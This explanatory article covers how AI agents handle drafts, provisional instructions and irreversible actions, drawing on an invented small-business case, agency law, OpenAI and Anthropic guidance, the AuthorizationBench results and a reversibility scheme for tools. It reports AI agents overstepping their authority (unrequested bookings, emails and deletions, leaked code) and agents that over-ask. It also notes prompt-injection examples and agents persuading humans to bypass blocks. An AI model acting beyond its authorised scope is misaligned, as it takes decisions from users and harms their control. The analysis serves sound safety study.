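# How AI agents should treat drafts, provisional instructions and unfinished work

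## What an AI agent does with an unfinished request

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to act on files, accounts or services. It works for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Agents now read mail, edit websites, run code, book tables and move money, often for people who have not finished thinking when they send the request. They leave out a figure, name a date they may change, or describe a plan they are still considering. A human assistant who knows the office usually notices that a request is unfinished, but an agent has only the request, the files it can access and any general rules its makers supplied. It can also act on a misreading within seconds.

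### How the loop works

The language model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model a text containing general rules, the user's request, and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. If the model's reply contains a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and fills in its inputs, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes again. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call or the harness stops the run.

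Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint. The agent's first tool call searches the mailbox, the second opens the message, and the third saves a reply as a draft. At the fourth turn, the model can either call the tool that sends the reply or tell the user that the reply is ready. Nothing in the loop marks this choice as different from the earlier ones, because the call that sends the reply is another line of text, about as long as the one that saved the draft.

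The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, can control what an agent does with an unfinished request. It can allow a call, block it, or pause it until a person approves. It can also offer the model a tool for saving drafts and none for sending them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes three parties who shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the model and so sets its general habits. The system deployer builds the software around the model, writes its general instructions and connects it to tools. The user supplies the goal. Any of them may limit the agent. The paper also suggests that deployers make long-running agents time out until a human reviews and reauthorises them.

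The paper gives an example in which several parties share responsibility for an agent's mistake. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have prevented the mistake by training the model better. The deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have denied the agent the power to buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others.

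Harness rules work on what a tool call contains, such as the tool's name, the number of recipients or the sum of money. A rule can hold every payment above $1,000, but it can't identify the payments a user is still considering, because a tool call has no field for that. The model has to judge from the request whether the user has decided, and if it judges wrongly, a harness that lets the call through passes on the mistake. Agents can also get around hard blocks. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent without permission for some action could email a person and persuade them to do it.

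### Why a misreading costs more than it does in a chat

Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, uses email to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. The chatbot drafts an email, while the agent finds the information, writes the message and sends it. When a chatbot misreads a half-formed request, the user reads the bad answer and discards it. The error can do damage only if the user copies the text into a mail program and sends it. Agents remove this review by the user, which is much of the reason people want them.

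An agent that acts on an unfinished request may complete a side effect, meaning a change outside its own working memory, before anyone has read its output. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, retells two cases from the summer of 2026 involving an assistant called Instinct. The investor Jason Yeh asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said Instinct sent an email on her behalf without consulting her, though she called the email innocuous. Vogel drew both stories from press reports (*Forbes* for the first, TechCrunch for the second), and neither includes a log showing which words the model read or what the harness allowed. Still, the restaurant case is a very clear example of an agent treating a request for information as an order.

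Longer tasks increase the risk of failure. Shavit and colleagues observe that an agent may need to take many correct actions in a row, so rare mistakes in single steps can make overall failure likely. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. In a chat, the user looks at each answer before asking for the next one, but an agent may misread something in the third step and take forty more steps based on that misreading.

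People may also learn of an agent's mistake late. Vogel cites a public record kept by the security firm Manifold, which lists 59 agent incidents since July 2025, 42 of them disclosed in the latest four months. The median incident took 70 days to come to light. The record mixes many kinds of failure and includes only what people chose to disclose, so it can't show how often agents misread requests. But the delay suggests that people shouldn't rely on noticing a wrong action in time to stop it.

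### Agents in people's own accounts

By the autumn of 2026 this no longer concerned only programmers. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public, on 8 September. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that the app passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, though only 30% of US users were still active after seven days. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. In late October Meta said Muse had more than 10 million users. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of those who had set Muse up used it daily and that connecting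 it to email or calendars was a popular use. Muse can also buy things through a service that links apps to customers' bank accounts.

The share of the public that uses agents is much less clear. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agentic AI and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults in which 68% used an agent every week for a personal task. Muse arrived between the two surveys, but one product with a few million weekly users cannot explain a gap that size. More likely, respondents counted different things as agents, and Rijo notes that the release behind the lower figure does not give the survey's definition of the term. Both figures come from companies with something to sell. Epoch AI's *One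 in five workers delegate work to AI* uses a better sample, 1,106 employed US adults from a probability-based panel, but it covers job tasks and does not show how many people let software act from their own accounts.

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, from unnamed sources, that major US banks were detecting outside agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents appeared to act independently of what the user had asked. Customers had usually let the agents in by giving them a username and password, against the bank's terms of service, as Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed "rogue" agents on its platforms. Many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity follows the user's wishes, since a transfer that the customer ordered and one that the agent inferred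 come through the same login. The bank is therefore unlikely to catch the mistake when an agent misreads an unfinished request.

### Dana's three tasks

Take an invented case. Dana owns a small firm that delivers coffee to offices. Her agent can use her mailbox, the firm's website and its bank account. On Tuesday morning she writes:

> We're putting prices up. Get an email ready for all 1,200 customers. I'm thinking 6%, but let me sleep on the number before anything goes out. Change the pricing page to match and put it live Friday. And pay Hartwell for the new boxes, I'll send you the right amount.

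A colleague would immediately see that Dana has decided some of this and left the rest open. In each task, it helps an agent to find the commit point, the step after which the principal can no longer control an effect.

| Task | What Dana has settled | What is still open | Commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-rise email | The recipients | The percentage, and her word to send | The mail service delivers the first message |
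| Pricing page | The page and the day | The percentage | The new page goes public |
| Payment to Hartwell | The supplier and the purpose | The amount | The bank releases the money |

Nearly all the work in these tasks comes before the commit point. The agent can read last year's letter, write a new one, build the customer list and lay out the page, and if Dana changes her mind on Wednesday she has lost nothing. After the commit point, the tasks differ in how much of the damage she can repair. Sending the email is a series of 1,200 small commitments, so an agent that stops after 300 has still told 300 customers about the new price.

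How easily an agent can identify the commit point depends on the tool. One website editor has separate commands for saving and publishing, so the commit point is clearly the publish command. Another publishes whatever the user saves. If an agent saves a draft of the price rise announcement in that editor on Tuesday, the announcement goes live that day, even if the agent only meant to save its progress.

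The tasks also depend on each other because the email and the page use the same number. If the email goes out at 6% and Dana then settles on 5%, Friday's page will contradict what every customer received.

### The terms

A *draft* is something prepared for review that its owner has not yet released. The agent's letter is a draft until Dana releases it, however polished it looks.

A *provisional instruction* is one that its author has marked, in words or by context, as not yet to be carried out. Dana clearly intends to send the email, but she has said that nothing goes out until she has slept on the number. What turns such an intention into a final instruction is a separate question, because people rarely announce the change.

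The payment, by contrast, is a *partial instruction*, one to which the author still means to add something that matters. Dana wants the agent to pay Hartwell and has put no hold on the payment, but she hasn't given the amount. Partial instructions are dangerous when the agent can fill the gap without help. If a Hartwell invoice for $4,800 is in the mailbox, the agent has everything it needs to make a valid payment, but Dana's phrase "the right amount" suggests that the invoice is wrong.

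A *standing instruction* governs later actions until the principal withdraws it or it expires. Suppose Dana told the agent in March to copy her bookkeeper on every supplier payment. That rule still applies even though Tuesday's message does not repeat it. A *hold* is a standing instruction not to act until the principal gives further instructions. Dana's remark about sleeping on the number places a hold on the email.

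*Unfinished work* is work that someone started but did not finish, and that the agent comes across during a task. The shared folder contains a file called "price letter v2", written by Dana's colleague Luis. It gives the increase as 8% and breaks off mid-sentence. It may be the latest thinking or an idea that Dana rejected a month ago. Nobody has told the agent to use, complete or delete it.

An agent's *scope* is the set of actions the principal has authorised for a task, which can be narrower than what the agent is able to do. Dana's mailbox login lets the agent read, write, send and delete, but for the email she has authorised it only to read and write. Vogel argues for the same separation in consumer products, saying that permission to read an inbox should not turn into permission to send from it.

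### Too early and too often

An agent can go wrong with Dana's message in two opposite ways. The first is to act too early, taking an action past its commit point while she is still deciding. For example, it sends the letter at 6% on Tuesday afternoon, or pays the $4,800 when Hartwell had agreed to take $600 off for damaged boxes. The agent may do every step competently, with the right customers, the right supplier and no typing errors, and still be wrong because it treated a thought as a decision.

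The other error is to ask so often that delegating is useless. If the agent wanted approval for each customer's message, at ten seconds apiece, Dana would need three hours and twenty minutes to approve them all, which is longer than sending the letter herself. More commonly, the agent asks a few small questions, about the subject line, then the greeting, then the font, and these wear people down too. Shavit and colleagues note that asking too often makes an agent less usable, and also reduces privacy when the answers are sensitive. Questions can also delay the work. If the agent asks on Friday morning whether it should really publish the page, and Dana is on a plane, the old prices stay up all weekend even though she had already said which day to publish.

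In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes trying three AI assistants on his inbox. He came to trust them to tell him what needed a reply, but he always turned down the replies they drafted. He did so because he wanted to know what went out in his name and found reviewing drafts tedious, not because he thought the drafts were bad. This is one columnist's habit, but it shows that an agent that never sends anything unasked can still leave its user with most of the work.

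Users can be wary of early action even when the agent has understood them. In the survey that Bacudo reports, half the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase *they had requested*. Some users will therefore want the agent to check with them before acting on even perfectly clear instructions, while others will resent being asked.

Fixing either error makes the other worse. A harness that pauses every call will never send Dana's letter early, but it will interrupt her all day. One that allows every call avoids the interruptions but may send the letter early. Shavit and colleagues propose defaults between these extremes. The agent should assume that users would rather not have their money spent, choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, and ask mainly when the answer would change what it does. These defaults work well for Dana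 on Tuesday. The agent writes the letter with the 6% clearly marked, prepares the page without publishing it, leaves Luis's file alone, and waits for the amount. The choice is harder on Friday if she still hasn't settled the number, because the least disruptive action is to leave the old page up, but she told the agent to change it.

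## What makes an instruction final

Dana hasn't labelled which parts of her Tuesday message are orders, so her agent has to work that out. An instruction is final when the principal has decided on an action and means the agent to carry it out without waiting for further word. One condition can be met without the other. Dana has decided to raise prices, but she may want to tell her largest customer herself. She has also assigned the agent a payment without having decided the amount.

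### Cues in the wording and around it

The verb is usually the best clue to whether an instruction is final. "Suggest" and "compare" ask for information, "draft" and "prepare" ask for something that stays with the principal, and "send", "pay" and "delete" ask for the step past the commit point. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks her agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily's request included the words "archive" and "delete", but the main verb was "suggest", so she was asking only for advice about those actions.

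Verbs such as "handle", "sort out" and "clean up" are harder to interpret because they specify a result but not the steps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

A hedge often makes only part of an instruction provisional. If Dana asks for an email and says "I'm thinking 6%" about a number in it, only the number is undecided. If Dana says "send it Thursday, or maybe Friday", only the day is. Some hedges are only polite. "You might want to copy Luis in" is probably an order when it comes from the owner of the firm.

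Questions have the same problem. In 1975 the philosopher John Searle analysed what he called indirect speech acts, such as "Can you pass the salt?", which is phrased as a question about ability but used as a request. To recognise one, an agent can consider whether a literal answer would be useful to the person asking. Dana knows that her agent can send email, so she has little reason to ask whether it can.

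Conditions can also be real or just polite. "Pay Hartwell if they confirm the discount" is a final instruction with a real condition, so the agent should wait for the confirmation even if it seems likely to come. In "Send it to Luis, if that's all right", the "if" is only polite and sets no condition.

The agent also has to know who is speaking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model Claude. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from the people whose interests it should consider. Hartwell's accounts clerk is in the second group. The agent should treat the clerk decently, but a message from the clerk reading "please pay today" doesn't authorize it to pay. Luis is a less clear case, because Dana may let him decide the wording of letters but nothing about money.

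Finally, an agent may read text that nobody addressed to it. OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text, files, images or the results of tool calls, unless someone with authority has delegated it to them. But people often paste text without quotation marks. In one of the company's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward the results to an outside address. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant provides the summary, points out the odd line and asks whether the user meant it.

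### The test from agency law

Merchants and companies have long acted through other people, so courts had to decide what counts as authority. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to the agent, that the principal wants the act. Under section 2.02, that authority covers acts the principal named or implied, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

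The agent's belief that it has authority must be reasonable as well as sincere. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the words, given everything the agent has notice of. If Dana has always used "send it over" to ask for a draft in her own inbox, an agent that knows this has no authority to send the draft to customers. The test also protects the agent, because if Dana writes "pay Hartwell $4,200 now", she has authorised the payment even if she is privately unsure.

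The restaurant booking that Vogel retells was a mistake because reserving a table was not incidental to the request. An agent asked to find open tables must search booking sites, but it can give a full answer without reserving anything.

It also matters when the agent acts. A belief that was reasonable on Tuesday may no longer be reasonable on Friday if Dana has since written something the agent can read.

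### Eight hard cases

Suppose Dana writes "Could you send this?" under a finished note to one customer. The agent should send it, because she would have no reason to ask whether it can. If she instead writes "Could you send this to all 1,200, or does the mail service stop at 500?", she is asking about the mail service's limit.

The meaning of "looks good" depends on what came before it. Dana has approved the text if she is replying to "Here is the letter", but she has approved sending it if the agent asked "Shall I send this letter to all 1,200 customers now?" An agent can therefore prevent much of this misunderstanding by naming the action and the recipients in its question, so that a two-word answer is unambiguous.

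On Wednesday morning Dana writes "6% it is". She had already chosen Friday for the pricing page, so her instruction is now complete and the agent can publish the page that day. She hasn't authorized the agent to send the email, which she only asked it to get ready. Most people in her office would still check with her before writing to 1,200 customers.

"Fine, just pay the $4,800" sounds grudging, but the order is final because Dana has decided to pay, even if reluctantly. If the mailbox also contains Hartwell's offer to take $600 off for damaged boxes, though, Dana may have forgotten it, so the agent should mention the offer before paying.

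Suppose the top line of Luis's unfinished price letter reads "SEND TO ALL BY THURSDAY". Luis may have written it for Dana or as a note to himself. The agent can learn something about the firm's plans from it, but it isn't an order to the agent. If Dana says "follow Luis's notes", she gives them some of her authority, which would cover his notes on wording and layout. She probably didn't also mean to cancel her own hold on sending.

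Dana approves a reply to a customer whose delivery came late, and an hour later a second customer complains about the same thing. Her "yes, send it" applied only to the first email, so the agent can reuse the wording in a new draft but needs her approval to send it. If she had written "yes, and answer the others the same way", she would have given a standing instruction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the newest version of OpenAI's rules, models should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.

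An agent that reads all of Dana's mail will also see her message asking Luis, "Can you get the letter out today?" The order is clear and comes from the principal, but she gave it to Luis. If the agent also acts on it, every customer may get the letter twice.

In the last case, Dana forwards an invoice from Hartwell and writes, "Can you take care of this?" The invoice lists a new bank account. She has clearly adopted the request to pay, but she may never have looked at the account number, and a changed account is a common sign of fraud. KIberblick reports that OpenAI uses nearly the same example, in which an agent that normally pays invoices automatically should ask first when the bank details have changed.

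### "Subject to contract"

In English contract law, negotiators can mark a whole exchange as provisional by heading their letters "subject to contract". Neither side is then bound until they sign a formal agreement, even if they have already agreed every term. In *Joanne Properties v Moneything Capital* (2020), two sides negotiated by letter and email over how to share a sum of money, and one argued that they had reached a binding deal. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that once the parties had begun negotiating "subject to contract", the condition covered their later messages too, unless they expressly dropped it or plainly implied that they had.

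This gives agents a useful default. Dana shouldn't have to repeat on Wednesday that nothing goes out, because Tuesday's words still apply. (Agents do sometimes lose track of a hold, which is a separate problem.)

Conduct can also end the condition. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), a supplier and a dairy company carried out a large project under a draft contract that was to have no effect until both had signed it. They never signed, but the UK Supreme Court held that they had waived the requirement by their conduct. Judges reached that view after a trial, with the whole history in front of them. An agent that inferred the same from Dana's behaviour, for example because she had told one customer about the new price, would be deciding in seconds with a fraction of the evidence. It is safer for an agent to treat the hold as lifted only when she says so.

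### Where the analogy with human agents fails

The legal test relies on a reasonable person in the agent's position, but a language model has less information than a human assistant would. A human assistant hears the doubt in Dana's voice and remembers last year's price rise, while the model has only text, and sometimes only part of it. OpenAI warns that very long ChatGPT conversations are cut to fit what the model can process, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Dana may therefore expect the agent to take into account something she told it earlier that it can no longer see.

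People can also easily tell their employer's voice from a sentence in a letter, but a model receives both as text. The harness can label each message as coming from the user or a tool, but it can't label the parts of a message that the user pasted from elsewhere.

Agency law mostly settles who bears a loss after something has gone wrong. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay damages or lose their job, which gives them a reason to be careful. A model can't pay damages, so the loss falls on the user or one of the companies involved. The loss can also be larger because a model works faster. A human assistant who misunderstood Dana and began writing to customers would reach perhaps thirty before she walked past the desk, and a model could reach many more in that time.

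Employees often avoid asking because they don't want to look slow or stupid. A model has an advantage here because it has no career to protect.

### OpenAI's rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's. Within a rank, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. Under these rules, a user who says "looks good" on Wednesday does not lift a hold they set on Tuesday, because the comment doesn't contradict the hold.

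The company also lists signs that the user may not mean what the message says: the instruction doesn't seem to fit with what they otherwise want, they may have forgotten a "not", or text of unclear origin may have got into the message. The model should then ask before taking any action that could do damage. If Dana writes "Please do send the letter until I've checked the figures", she has almost certainly left out a word, and the agent should ask which one.

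For tasks with many steps, the user and the model need a shared understanding of scope, including which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause. The model may not exceed this scope even if doing so seems best for the user, though it can ask for a wider one. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured format, with fields for the permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost. Every scope must have a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

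In one example, a user planning a trip to London gives the dates and the area for the hotel, and adds "Go ahead and book everything". The instruction sounds final, and the user has decided to travel, but they haven't said how much the agent can spend. In the reply that OpenAI prefers, the agent lists the planned bookings, a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then asks the user to approve everything at once before it makes the first booking.

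Within the agreed scope, the model should keep side effects small, particularly irreversible ones, and prefer steps that it can easily reverse itself. If a user asks it to delete six months of promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. This goes rather far, since the meaning of "delete" is clear and some users will find the offer tiresome. OpenAI itself warns that too many trivial confirmations could make people approve everything out of habit.

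OpenAI has since updated the document on 18 August 2026, largely to cover teenagers and how models handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*). It made a larger revision on 29 October, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. However, the rules on side effects moved down from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set them aside. Mowshowitz regretted this, but also reported the view of Anthropic's model Opus that it changes little, given what users could already do.

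Under another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, on unfinished decisions, the model may consider how a user would see things on reflection and may point out, for instance, that they could regret sending an angry email. But a guess about the user's eventual choice, however good, doesn't count as the choice. An agent that has handled Dana's mail for a year might be 95% sure that she'll settle on 6%, but it would still have to wait for her to decide. The same holds for habits it has noticed. KIberblick reports that preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

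OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, the company's always-on agents. Users decide what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several to choose from, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude would be taking Dana too literally if its price letter gave the 6% but no starting date, and too liberally if the letter also announced new delivery days.

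Anthropic asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions in autonomous work, where mistakes can spread further. It thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. But inaction has downsides too, and Anthropic never considers being unhelpful automatically safe.

The two companies would probably want the same behaviour in most of Dana's cases, but they differ in how well a user can predict it. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and suit situations where errors are severe. That is a good argument for a fixed rule at the commit point, such as "no mass email without an explicit order to send", with judgment used for the work before it. If the agent relies on judgment alone, Dana can't be sure which of her remarks will make it send 1,200 emails.

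Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies admit that their models fall short of it. OpenAI admitted this again when it published the October revision (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark released in October 2026, to measure whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone too far, collected from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" that set out the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions the user had not authorised. In one case the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent read a forum but not post there. During a test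 run the agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it had already broken the contract by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply.

The team expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The tasks cover ten fields, from travel to healthcare. Some pressures come from the instruction itself, such as a vague limit or an old order that still seems to apply. Others come from the surroundings, such as a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, or a shortcut around a tedious procedure. In two of the 14 types of pressure, an outsider maliciously plants a command or a forged approval. An agent can always finish the task without overstepping, and the software doesn't block the forbidden action. If the agent asks, a simulated user answers and refuses anything outside the contract.

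Four models each ran every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs.

| Comparison | Runs with overstepping | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst configuration | 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 26.6% (GLM 5.3), both at high effort in OpenAI's harness | |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
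| Malicious injection and benign pressure, 87 matched pairs of tasks | 17.6% and 23.5% | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Direct harm and no direct harm, 91 matched pairs | 17.9% and 20.8% | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | Significant association (p < 0.001) |

Zhang and colleagues measured a 19.2% rate of overstepping on tasks they built from known failures, with pressure on the agent in each. The rate therefore describes awkward situations rather than everyday use, and it doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. In another respect the figure is too low, because they counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so an agent that did something else without permission passed.

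A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97. In one of the disagreements, a performer had asked the AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and the AI also included the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human judged that this went beyond the request, while the model classified the additions as context. Reasonable people could disagree about such cases, and no benchmark can remove them.

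Agents often finished the job but went out of scope along the way. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, and 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorised action. Across the 12 pairings of model and harness, higher reasoning effort changed the rate of unauthorised actions by between -5.9 and +5.6 points, and none of these changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. The harness mattered for at least one model, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in Anthropic's. These rates will date quickly. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from most of ChatGPT on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, and has already released two newer models.

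The result on benign pressure matters most for unfinished instructions. An agent that resists attackers well may still misread its own user. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that developers have worked hard on planted commands and a model can learn to recognize them as suspicious, while a vague limit or an expired order looks like part of the job.

In every model and harness, agents overstepped less in runs where they consulted the user, and the link held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and field (odds ratio 0.60). Asking may not have caused the improvement, because agents chose when to ask, and one that asks may already have noticed the boundary. The simulated user also always replied and always knew the limits of the task, whereas real people are sometimes away or undecided, and they get tired of questions. The researchers want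 studies with real users before anyone treats the link as causal. About one in seven of the runs in which the agent asked still included an unauthorised action.

### Overstepping without harm

Emily checked her mailbox and found that the deleted messages were promotions. Zhang and colleagues think the agent still failed her, because it made a decision she had kept for herself. That weakens her control and gives her less reason to trust the agent next time. If she uses it at work, she may also have to answer for what it did. The *Restatement* supports this view, since it requires agents to act only within their actual authority, whether or not anyone suffers a loss.

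The contrary view is that people use agents to get results, and Emily got a tidier inbox. If she would have said "of course" when asked, it is hard to name what she lost, and an agent that asks before every harmless extra step will keep interrupting her. Most safety benchmarks apply this view in practice by scoring only the consequences. Agency law also allows for it, because a principal can ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, which makes the act as valid as if she had ordered it.

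Some of the disagreement disappears once incidental acts count as authorised. The agent could open Emily's messages in order to sort them, but it overstepped when it deleted them, because she had asked only for suggestions. She can choose to ratify the deletion afterwards, but the agent can't rely on that in advance.

The better reason to count harmless cases is that they show how an agent may behave when more is at stake. In the matched pairs, the forbidden action stayed the same and only the value or sensitivity of what it affected changed. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash held back significantly more when the action would do direct harm. For the other three, a harmless overstep is a reasonable sign that a harmful one could follow. Early users of Instinct, the assistant that booked the unwanted table, had some reason to worry about more than one innocuous email. The AI Downside's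 *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) also reports that the assistant kept showing a user's inbox hours after the user had revoked its access.

Developers can reasonably penalise a deleted promotion less than a lost contract. But Zhang and colleagues found that 36.6% of the overstepping they observed occurred in tasks without direct harm, and a test that scored only damage would have missed those cases.

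## Which actions can be taken back

Emily's agent deleted promotional emails when she had asked only for suggestions. She could probably have recovered them, because most mail services keep deleted messages for some weeks. If the agent had replied to one of the senders instead, she could not have taken the reply back. The harm from a misreading depends on what the tool does, who sees the result and how soon the user notices.

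### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. If Dana's agent changes "6%" to "5%" in a private draft and then changes it back, the mistake has no lasting effect.

An action is compensable if nobody can erase it but someone can make up for its effects with no more loss or inconvenience than the principal accepts. If the agent pays Hartwell $4,800 instead of $4,200, Hartwell can return $600 or take it off the next invoice. Dana's bank statement will still show the overpayment, and she will have been $600 short for a few days, but she will probably accept that.

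An action is irreversible if neither remedy works. If the agent tells one customer what another customer pays, Dana can apologise, but the first customer still knows the price.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the earlier state in full.
2. The principal can put that state back with the permissions they already have, without another person's help.
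3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Systems often meet one condition and fail another. An activity log may record a customer's old address, but Dana can't restore it if only her web host's staff can edit the database. Even if she can edit it, the third condition fails once a courier has used the wrong address. The conditions also depend on facts that a tool call doesn't contain, such as whether a folder has a version history from which a deleted file can be restored.

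### Reversibility, severity and permission

An agent has to estimate how bad a mistake would be as well as whether anyone could undo it, because a reversible action can do serious harm and an irreversible one can be trivial. If the agent takes Dana's ordering page offline on her busiest morning, she can restore the page but will still have lost that morning's orders. Thanking Luis twice for the same file can't be undone, but it does little harm.

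Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine whether the agent has permission to take it. Once Dana says "send the letter at 6% now", the agent may send it, although nobody can take it back. The agent has no such permission to rewrite Luis's unfinished letter, even if the folder keeps every earlier version, which would make the rewrite easier to repair.

When the company behind the AI code editor Cursor built a small model to review its agents' actions before they run, it found that the same command could be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. The model therefore evaluates each action together with the user's request and the consequences of a mistake, and allows more when the security stakes are low.

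### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi's paper, published in November 2026, turns these distinctions into labels that software can read before an agent calls a tool. For each of the five classes, it suggests a rule for how freely the agent may act.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act |
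| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then tell the principal |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make it good | Never act without explicit authorisation |

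The class describes what happens when a call works as intended, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. The class can also depend on the call's inputs. For example, a file editor may have a preview option that shows a change without saving it. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. When a change merely triggers a notification, Waghmare and Sufi classify the change and ignore the notification. That is debatable, because if an agent edits a shared price list and the software emails every viewer, the agent could fully restore the old file after twenty people have already read the new price.

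The two researchers used the scheme to label 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore irreversible under this scheme. These figures count each tool once, however often agents use it.

### How far the labels agree

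MCP tools can carry labels indicating whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their own classes for the 481 tools where they could verify the labels. The result differed from their own classification for 118 tools, about a quarter. The tool's label gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the looser one for 33.

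Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the standard labels cannot express that an action is compensable. But it also affected when an agent would ask for approval. If approval were required from R2 upwards, an agent relying on the tools' own labels would run 20 tools without the approval that the researchers' labels required, and would ask unnecessarily, by the researchers' labels, about 41 others. Ten tools that the researchers classed as irreversible were read-only according to their own labels.

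The researchers' labels are not a reliable standard either. The researchers drafted them with AI help, and Sufi, a coauthor, then reviewed a sample of 150 tools. For 139 of the 148 tools that received a rating, Sufi approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Even so, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were stricter and six were looser. Because the review relied on one coauthor working with AI help, the 51% match does not measure how accurate the labels are.

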